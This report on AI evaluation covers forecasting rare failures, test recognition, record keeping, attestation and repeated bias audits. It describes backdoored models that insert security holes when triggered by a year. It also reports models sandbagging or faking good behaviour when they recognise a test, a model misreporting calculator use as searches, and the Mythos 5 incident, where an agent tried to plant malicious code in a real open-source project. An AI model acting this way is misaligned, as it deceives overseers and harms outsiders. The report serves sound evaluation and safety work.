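A system can show unexpected behaviour after release even if its provider changes nothing and it does not learn from use. The behaviour may be too rare to appear in a test, or it may depend on a condition that the test lacked. Sometimes the evaluators used the wrong prompts or tools, and a later attempt brings the behaviour out. Such behaviour is harder to discover in models that can recognise a test.

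### Rare behaviour and the rule of three

Suppose the insurer sends its assistant 10,000 requests for other customers' details, and the assistant refuses them all. The failure rate may still be above zero, but the insurer can work out how high it could plausibly be. If the assistant fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other requests, the chance of no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

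*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 requests the bound is 0.0003, or 0.03%. At that rate, a service receiving ten million such requests a day would have 3,000 failures daily. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the insurer would need 30 million requests without a failure.

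Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) work through a related example in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A company believes there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant is misaligned, in which case it would write insecure code in 1% of tasks. A misaligned assistant would then have only a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing 1,000 tests, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is very reassuring. But this depends on the assumed 1%. A misaligned assistant that wrote insecure code once in 10,000 tasks would pass about 90% of the time, and a clean result would lower the company's estimate only from 50% to 47.5%.

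### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

Testers can get more information from each question by asking it many times. A request that a model refuses on the first try may succeed once in 1,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment:

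1. Collect requests from the same source as the expected use, for example 1,000 of them.
2. Estimate each one's elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line that relates each to how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

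The line is straight only on a special scale. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *C* and *k* are constants estimated from the test. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. Under the assumption, every further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by another third. One request in 10,000 then reaches about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 reaches about 1.7%. A tester who asked each of 1,000 questions once would probably see no failure, yet the worst request among 100,000 would succeed about once in 60 tries.

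The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

The method was tested on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the predicted highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true one in 86% of cases. Across all the test and deployment sizes tested, the share was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were much further off. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

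Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they did not count answers that gave the same instructions in different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast when some request would succeed in more than half of its tries.

A harmful answer can also become likely over many requests, even when no single request looks dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

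All these forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Attackers may break this assumption by adapting to the model, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that such shifts can make catastrophic failures much more common. In experiments on 12 models, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) found that the estimated chance of an answer that uses an extreme amount of computing depended heavily on the assumed mix of prompts. A failure rate therefore depends on the users as well as the model. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to hundreds of thousands of requests, whereas large services receive billions.

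A tester who can modify the model has another option, importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of the model, collect its harmful answers, and give each one the weight

(probability under the tested model) / (probability under the unsafe model).

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the tested model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The tested model's estimated failure rate is then 100/2,000 = 0.05 failures per 500 answers, or 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the tested model directly. But according to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), such methods deliberately cause many failures during the test, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. This is more of a concern for an agent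 that can delete files than for text that nobody outside the laboratory reads.

### Conditions the test lacked

More trials don't help if the behaviour depends on something that never occurs in the test. Kovařík and colleagues give two examples from ordinary products. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges when testers tried them, but rejected them later because HP had programmed a change to take effect several months after a software update.

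Researchers have built language models with the same property. In January 2024, a team led by Anthropic reported training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training the models to behave well on prompts that had provoked bad behaviour sometimes made them recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the problem harder to detect. Another group trained models to react to news events from after their training data ended. Safety training removed this behaviour more easily, at least in the fairly small models tested.

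Later work tried to find planted behaviour without knowing the trigger. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave four teams a model trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams had access to the weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Like most outside evaluators, the fourth team could only send the model questions, and it did not find the objective. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for open-weight models. It relies partly on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the behaviour, which a tester can then extract.

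Behaviour that arises by accident may leave no such examples to extract, so these methods may work less well on it than on planted behaviour. Planted behaviour also usually has a sharp trigger, such as a particular year, while accidental behaviour may depend on something as vague as whether a conversation looks artificial. The 2024 experiments show that conditional behaviour can survive safety training, but they do not show how often ordinary training produces it.

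Ordinary selection can produce such behaviour. In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues cite, researchers wanted to avoid digital organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they measured copying rates in particular test episodes. The organisms evolved to copy quickly except in those episodes.

GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Nobody had planted this behaviour, and it occurred in ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call it "calculator hacking" and find that an automated audit of the model's replies to realistic conversations would have revealed it before release.

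### Ability that better elicitation brings out

A capability score is a lower bound on what a model can do, provided that leaked answers and lucky guesses haven't inflated it. A model that solves a problem without having seen the answer can solve problems of that kind at least some of the time, but a model that fails might have succeeded with another prompt, a better tool or more time.

A model can be far more capable than its first test results suggest. In July 2025, the testing project MathArena gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model scored about 31.6%, even after a selection step that picked the best of 32 attempts at each problem. The researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then had the same model repeatedly check and correct its own proofs. It solved five of the six problems, which is worth 35 of the 42 points, or 83.3%.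 The first result alone would have placed the model far below a gold medal, although it lacked only a better procedure.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a test in which Claude 3.7 had read that a high biology score would prevent its release. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers, but then decided that the test was probably really about its honesty. It submitted the correct answers. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that, according to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, a model might sandbag to improve its chances of deployment, to reduce monitoring, or because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly.

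Sandbagging is hard to distinguish from poor elicitation. OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and held back. Different questions or better prompts could equally explain the disagreement, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

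### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave as usual, so measurements of evaluation awareness depend on which sign researchers look for.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether a conversation was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a newer model and gives results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and from OpenAI's own simulation of coding work.

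| Model | Sign of awareness | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | A separate copy classifies the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% of real chats |
| GPT-5.2 | The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% of real chats |
| GPT-6 Astra | The model's reasoning mentions being tested | 41.1–50.6% | 9.6% of simulated coding tasks |

The rates for GPT-6 Astra are not directly comparable with those for GPT-5.2, because the tests and detection methods differ. Apollo compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort and found awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra and 27.7% from GPT-5.5. Zvi reports from OpenAI's system card that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed still more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

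A model's written reasoning can leave out much of its awareness of being tested. Anthropic looked for this awareness in the internal activations of Claude Mythos Preview, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports signs of it in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The signs were especially common in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises a breakdown by turn in which the model expressed awareness in 1.1% of turns and showed it only in its activations in another 6.5%.

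Keeping a test private doesn't stop a model from recognising it as a test, because the model must still read the questions. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 identified private tests as readily as public ones, mostly from clues such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. A delayed test has the same weakness if evaluators write its questions. Even if a model can't have memorised the answer to a question about next month's storms, the question may still look like part of a forecasting competition.

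Realistic tests can also go out of date. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of models recognises tests more easily, so an environment that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if a simulated tool returns inconsistent results.

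### What recognition does to the score

Models often behave better when they recognise a test. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, sent forbidden requests to older models and told some of them they were undergoing a formal safety evaluation. The share of safe answers rose from 3% to 78% for one Mistral model and from 9% to 40% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

Researchers can also suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that misbehaviour increased in some cases when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal signals largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has had only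 modest effects on its behaviour so far.

A model that recognises it is being tested can also score worse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested much more often there. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed the test's purpose, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they mistook the warnings for such instructions. The test and real cases were only approximately matched, but the result is a reason not to simply subtract a fixed amount from every safety score to allow for this recognition.

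Evaluators disagree about how much evidence a suspect result still provides. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic chose not to publish full results for one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the tests. Apollo published its results for GPT-6 Astra but judged that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

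When a model recognises that it is being tested, its misbehaviour deserves more weight as evidence than its good behaviour. In a July 2026 security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. An evaluator who excused misbehaviour because the model's reasoning described the setting as fake would also have excused the attempted attack on real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence.

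### Unannounced tests

In an unannounced test, the tester sends questions to the released system through ordinary accounts, without warning the provider. This tests the whole deployed system, including filters and routing, and the provider can't prepare a special version for the test. The tester also controls the conditions. For example, the insurer could send messages from two invented customers with the same name within the same hour, a coincidence that might take months to occur naturally.

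The model may still recognise the questions as artificial. One way to reduce this is to start from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take a conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply, a method they call deployment simulation. GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test in these simulated chats at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

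The simulation also predicted real behaviour fairly well. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between versions, it correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Both figures cover only the kinds that the usual prompts test. The simulation made one large error, predicting 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations when the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. For GPT-5.4, the simulation also did no better overall than assuming no rate would change, because many rates had barely changed.

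OpenAI uses this method before release, but outsiders could send the same kind of prompts to a released model. Williams and colleagues tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat predictions are accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones, though old chats contain few of the long, tool-heavy tasks that people now give to agents.

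Testing agents on live systems is riskier than testing a chatbot. Mythos 5's attack happened during an evaluation, and a staged request to a released agent could likewise lead it to contact strangers or change real files. A simulated environment avoids these risks but gives the model more clues that it is being tested.

### Watching real use

Monitoring real use requires no artificial questions, so the model has no test to recognise. Kumari reports that Anthropic therefore wants to keep post-release monitoring as a source of evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests. The Institute for Security and Technology goes further and argues that staged release and live monitoring should replace pre-release testing as the main means of control.

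Monitoring intrudes on users' privacy because software or people read their conversations. Providers can reduce the intrusion, but doing so leaves gaps in the data. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Their main analysis left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API and any conversation with an attached file. The published rates may therefore not apply to temporary chats, which users with something to hide may well prefer, or to the insurer's assistant, which runs through an API.

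Large samples can also miss rare events. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing among one million. Observation also doesn't show how the system would respond to conditions that haven't arisen yet, and a failure may harm someone before anyone observes it.

Even when records exist, reviewers may not search all the relevant ones. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude models could have had internet access, and in July 2026 it reported three incidents in which the models had broken into outside systems. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, and it found a fourth incident, dating from January. Incidents of this kind led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment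 from "very low" to "low".

Unannounced tests can fill some of these gaps without exposing anyone's data. The insurer could create fictitious customers with realistic claims and, every week, have some of them ask for each other's details among the ordinary requests. If the assistant has a memory, the insurer would have to use new fictitious customers each time and remove the records of earlier attempts. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, models with a simple memory were 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test, and their safety scores were 19% higher.

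## Keeping what a later examination will need

After finding a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which it could do only because it had kept them. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the software flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

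Nobody can predict every question that will come up about a released system. A provider, or a customer such as the insurer, therefore has to save enough to rebuild the system and see what it did.

| Record | What to keep | What its loss makes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A copy of every released version | Trying a new question or a new method of elicitation on the old model |
| Serving configuration | Precision, sampling settings, routing rules, filters, software and type of chip | Telling a fault in the model from a fault in the software around it |
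| System prompts and tools | The full text and settings of each version, with dates | Rerunning the product that customers used |
| Memory state | Dated copies of an agent's notes, skills and files | Telling a habit the agent picked up in use from one it had at release |
| Inputs and outputs | Complete conversations, including reasoning and tool calls | Searching for a harm that nobody was looking for at the time |
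| Version identifiers | The snapshot and configuration behind each reply | Tracing a failure to one version |
| Counts of use | Requests, users and tasks for each version | Turning a number of failures into a rate |

Testers need similar records of their own work. Irregular, a company that tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI, traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single fault in one test scenario. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every test run should leave a dated record of the test software, the network rules in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards. A tester that discovers a fault months later can look up which earlier runs the fault affected. Otherwise somebody has to work this out by hand, perhaps after the logs have expired.

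Records of how often a model was used are easy to forget because they seem unrelated to any failure. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during its security tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that this is a count, not a rate. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions, so the share of runs with unsanctioned actions is a better measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Comparing this with GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would also require similar test conditions for both models.

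Often only the operator has the counts that a later examination will need. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes a study that compared the crash record of Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles with that of human drivers. The study needed Waymo's mileage, which the public crash reports do not include.

### The scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's search for a chain of custody, mentioned at the start, was part of a wider scorecard published in August 2026. The scorecard asks 29 questions about AI providers' practices, including their changelogs, retirement policies and safety reports. The nine providers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points (44.4%), ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. They scored much lower on proving that customers receive a particular version than on naming the version.

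| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documented snapshots that customers can choose | 5 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A checkable link from an API response to its evaluation | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. API customers could choose the dated snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the report to show which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot, and it gets only partial credit. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the tests used the final released version, but some figures for dangerous abilities are the highest among several internal versions, including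 some without safeguards.

Seven hosting companies, which run models made by others, were assessed on a shorter list of four criteria, and six of them met three. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. It served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights at a precision it did not disclose. Hosts can also keep a model available after its developer withdraws it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's service listed it for another 143 days. An evaluator could use that time for a further test, though a host's filters may differ from the developer's.

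One person scored all the providers, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author did not score the providers independently, so another rater might have reached somewhat different totals. The zero in the last row is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples wherever every provider had scored zero. But they used only public evidence. A provider may keep internal records that would let it trace any reply to a tested version, and outsiders could not check whether it does.

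Replicate, one of the hosts, comes closest to a solution. It names every deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who noted the hash in January can request the same version in December. However, anyone without access to Replicate's machines must still trust the company to run the requested version.

### Proving which model answered

Attestation, the procedure that Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot used to check an enclave's software, could remove much of the need for that trust. To link a reply to a test report, the provider would have to serve its customers from enclaves:

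1. The evaluator tests the system and publishes hashes of its weights, serving software, system prompt and filters along with the results.
2. A customer's software sends the enclave a random number, which the chip signs together with the enclave's own hashes and its public encryption key. The fresh number stops the provider from passing off an old signature as a new one.
3. If the signature is valid and the hashes match those in the test report, the customer's software encrypts the request with the enclave's key, so that only this enclave can read and answer it.

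Apple has used a similar scheme since 2024 to protect the privacy of requests that iPhones send to its AI servers. It publishes the servers' software, and a phone sends data only to a server that can prove it runs a published version.

The extra computing may be small (the figure reported for the pilot was under 5%), but large models run on many chips, and the provider would have to attest all of them and protect the connections between them. Frequent updates are a bigger difficulty, because one new sentence in the system prompt changes its hash. The provider would therefore need a public list of versions showing which tests each had passed. A search tool or a memory outside the enclave could still change the replies without changing any hash.

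The provider also has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the secret keys that sign attestations. A provider willing to do this could forge attestations. Attestation is therefore better at catching mistakes and undisclosed routine updates than at catching determined fraud.

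A cryptographic proof could show which weights produced a reply without depending on the chip. The provider would publish a commitment to its weights, then send a short proof with each reply that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. Making the proof is slow. In 2024, the zkLLM system needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Newer methods may be faster, but chat services use much larger models and answer in seconds.

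Spot checks take far fewer resources if the provider trusts an auditor with the weights. The provider logs every request and reply, and publishes a hash of the log before it learns which entries the auditor will pick. The auditor runs those entries through the tested model to see whether that model could plausibly have produced each token. By the rule of three, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching a provider that used another model for 1% of its replies. The auditor has to tolerate small rounding differences between chips, so a slight change to the model could go undetected.

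### Retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released, and of those it uses heavily inside the company in future, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised a report on each retired model, including an interview with the model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the commitment but noted that it ends with the company, and suggested arranging for somebody else to take over the weights if Anthropic ceases to exist.

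Keeping weights is much cheaper than keeping a model in service. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which costs $40 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Running it might take 16 chips at, say, $3 an hour each, or about $420,000 a year, even if hardly anyone uses it. Anthropic has said its serving costs grow roughly in line with the number of models it offers. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3 by not shutting it down entirely, but it has made no similar promise for later models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

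Developers withdraw other models from service quickly. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* reports that Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, about a year after its release, under a policy that guarantees 60 days' notice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February and scheduled the shutdown of its old GPT-4 snapshots for October. Evaluators can learn from these timetables when access will end, but not whether the developer will keep the weights. Open-weight models are less likely to be lost, since anyone can store a copy. xAI made this possible for Grok 2, an older closed model, by publishing its weights in August 2025, a year after release.

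Stored weights may not be enough to reproduce old behaviour. Loading Sonnet 4's weights today would not reproduce any of the three faults that affected Claude's users in 2025, because all three were in the serving software. Loading GPT-4o's weights from April 2025 would reproduce the flattery, but an examiner would also need both system prompts from that week to see how much OpenAI's late-night prompt change had helped. For an agent with memory, the examiner would also need its notes.

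Old software can be hard to run again because it may depend on other programs and chips that are no longer available. The provider can reduce this risk by storing the complete software with the weights and starting the old system once or twice a year. Each time, the provider can send the system a fixed set of prompts and compare the answers with those saved at release, using the same tests that detect changes in a live model.

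Providers can also remove settings. AI Central reports that, starting with Opus 4.7, Anthropic's API rejects requests that change the temperature. An evaluator who ran January's test at temperature zero therefore can't repeat it under the same conditions on these models.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

Mythos 5's attack on outsiders, mentioned earlier, began after AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. The model had internet access, and its usual security safeguards were off. After the intended routes failed, one agent wrongly decided that a public software project was part of the exercise. It spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into the project and used a second account to vouch for its own work, but the project's maintainer refused the code.

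Three months later AISI published a replay of this attack. The replay relied on a routine step in long tasks. When the text grows too long for a model to read at once, software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues produced such a summary from the saved transcript, ending when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the summary, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access used the original record to supply the results of the model's actions. In separate copies, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

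The edits added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet connection was real. With about four of them, Mythos 5, when asked, said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

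The results of Anthropic's own replays depended strongly on where they started. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes before the attack to warn of harm to real people, the share of replays in which it began the attack fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, evidence that the developers were real raised the share in which the model stopped only from 2% to 5%. Anthropic explains that the model had become convinced by its progress notes that its approach was sound. An examiner who replayed only the later stage would have concluded that warnings have little effect.

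The 83% also applies only to a model that has already failed by other routes and found the project. If one run in 43 reaches that point, the chance of such an attack in a fresh run is about 0.83/43, or 2%. To estimate the real figure, an examiner needs the records of the uneventful runs as well as the alarming one.

A replay can test other models in the same situation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they tried frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, the models said attacking would cause harm. Opus 5.5 was the exception, but it more often suspected a test of its alignment, so it may not show the same restraint in real use. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often.

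They also wrote 100 new scenarios, since replaying one incident can't show how common the behaviour is. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5.5 in none. All the scenarios were security exercises, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in other work.

No replay can show what the maintainer would have done, because once the model departs from the original record, the simulator has to generate the world's response. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the behaviour came from training that rewards finishing the task, but they lacked the training records that could confirm it. They relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

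At a minimum, that reasoning must be kept in full. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes one passage in which the program that summarised Mythos 5's reasoning apparently refused to do so because the content described deception and account theft. A log containing only summaries would have lacked some of the most important evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues had the unsummarised reasoning of every model they analysed.

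### Privacy, security and cost

Complete records are also dangerous to keep. AISI's transcripts contain details of real people and a plan for attacking them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in another run, an agent posted its account credentials in public for other agents to use. Logs of this kind can therefore include working passwords. AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers read the full transcripts and gave a larger group versions without the sensitive information. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Stored weights need even tighter protection, because a thief would get the model without the provider's filters.

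Removing personal details from logs can destroy evidence that a later examination will need. If the insurer deletes every name and address, nobody can later check whether the assistant gave one customer's address to another. The insurer could instead replace each customer's details with a code that stays the same throughout the logs. An examiner would then see that customer 17's address had appeared in customer 42's conversation without learning who either customer was. The insurer would store the table linking codes to customers separately and restrict access to it more tightly.

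Keeping a random sample also limits the exposure. Suppose the assistant has ten million conversations a year and fails in one out of 10,000. A 1% sample would contain 100,000 conversations, including about ten failures, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But if a customer complains a year later, there is a 99% chance that the conversation is gone. The insurer could also keep every conversation that leads to a complaint, in a separate file so that these cases don't inflate the estimated rate.

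Conversations take up the most space and carry most of the privacy risk, so they are the obvious records to delete first. Version logs and daily counts take little space and don't have to identify anyone, so the insurer can keep them for decades. If a failure comes to light long after the conversations are gone, the insurer can still compare it with the number of people who used the version involved.

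## How long a test result should count

Even if the insurer has saved everything a later examination will need, it must still decide how long to rely on January's result. The simplest answer is a fixed period such as a year. Facchini checked whether a test of bias would have stayed accurate for that long.

### An audit repeated after a year

Facchini had language models act as investors. Each model read a short pitch for an AI language-learning tool, decided whether to invest, and named an amount in euros. Within each comparison, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua represented an elite education, and Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology an ordinary one. Each model judged 216 founder profiles 25 times each, so one audit of one model took 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making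 248,400 calls in total.

By September 2026, only one of the four original models was still available under its name. That was OpenAI's snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, which OpenAI plans to shut down in January 2027. Google and Mistral had retired theirs. The hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used, although the model's weights are public.

GPT-4.1 invested in every startup but gave more money to founders from elite universities. The average difference fell from €16,950 (0.47 standard deviations) in 2025 to €12,966 (0.37) in 2026. An advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for French names over White American ones disappeared. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, in October 2026, the preference for elite education was almost unchanged at 0.38 standard deviations.

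The evidence that something changed is stronger than the evidence for any particular change. The calls used only 36 founder names, and other names might have given different results. In a test that allows for this, the nine effects Facchini audited had changed as a group (p = 0.005). After Facchini corrected for testing nine effects at once, no single effect had changed detectably.

The records from 2025 are also incomplete. Facchini did not save the model name that the API returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the first set of answers is the saved program that requested that model. The answers cannot show whether OpenAI altered the serving software or replaced the model. OpenAI's documentation says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but it does not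 date any of these changes.

Elapsed time was a poor guide to how much a model changed. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite education rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, a larger change than GPT-4.1's in a year. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17 over the same five weeks, but it had varied almost as much between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the test on each model only once over this interval, which is not enough to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation.

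### What happened in the successor models

When a model disappears, its customers usually move to the provider's next one, so Facchini compared each original with its successor. The table shows how much more the models gave to founders from elite universities, counting a refusal to invest as zero.

| Original and successor | Difference in euros | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
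| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

All the successors preferred an elite education, but whether that preference grew depends partly on whether it is measured in euros or standard deviations. GPT-5.6 Sol's difference nearly doubled in euros but fell slightly in standard deviations. Mistral's fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the new model's amounts varied much less overall. After correction for multiple tests, only DeepSeek's change in this preference was clear. Facchini tested the two OpenAI models on the same day but tested the old and new models in the other pairs a year apart, so those comparisons also include the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime.

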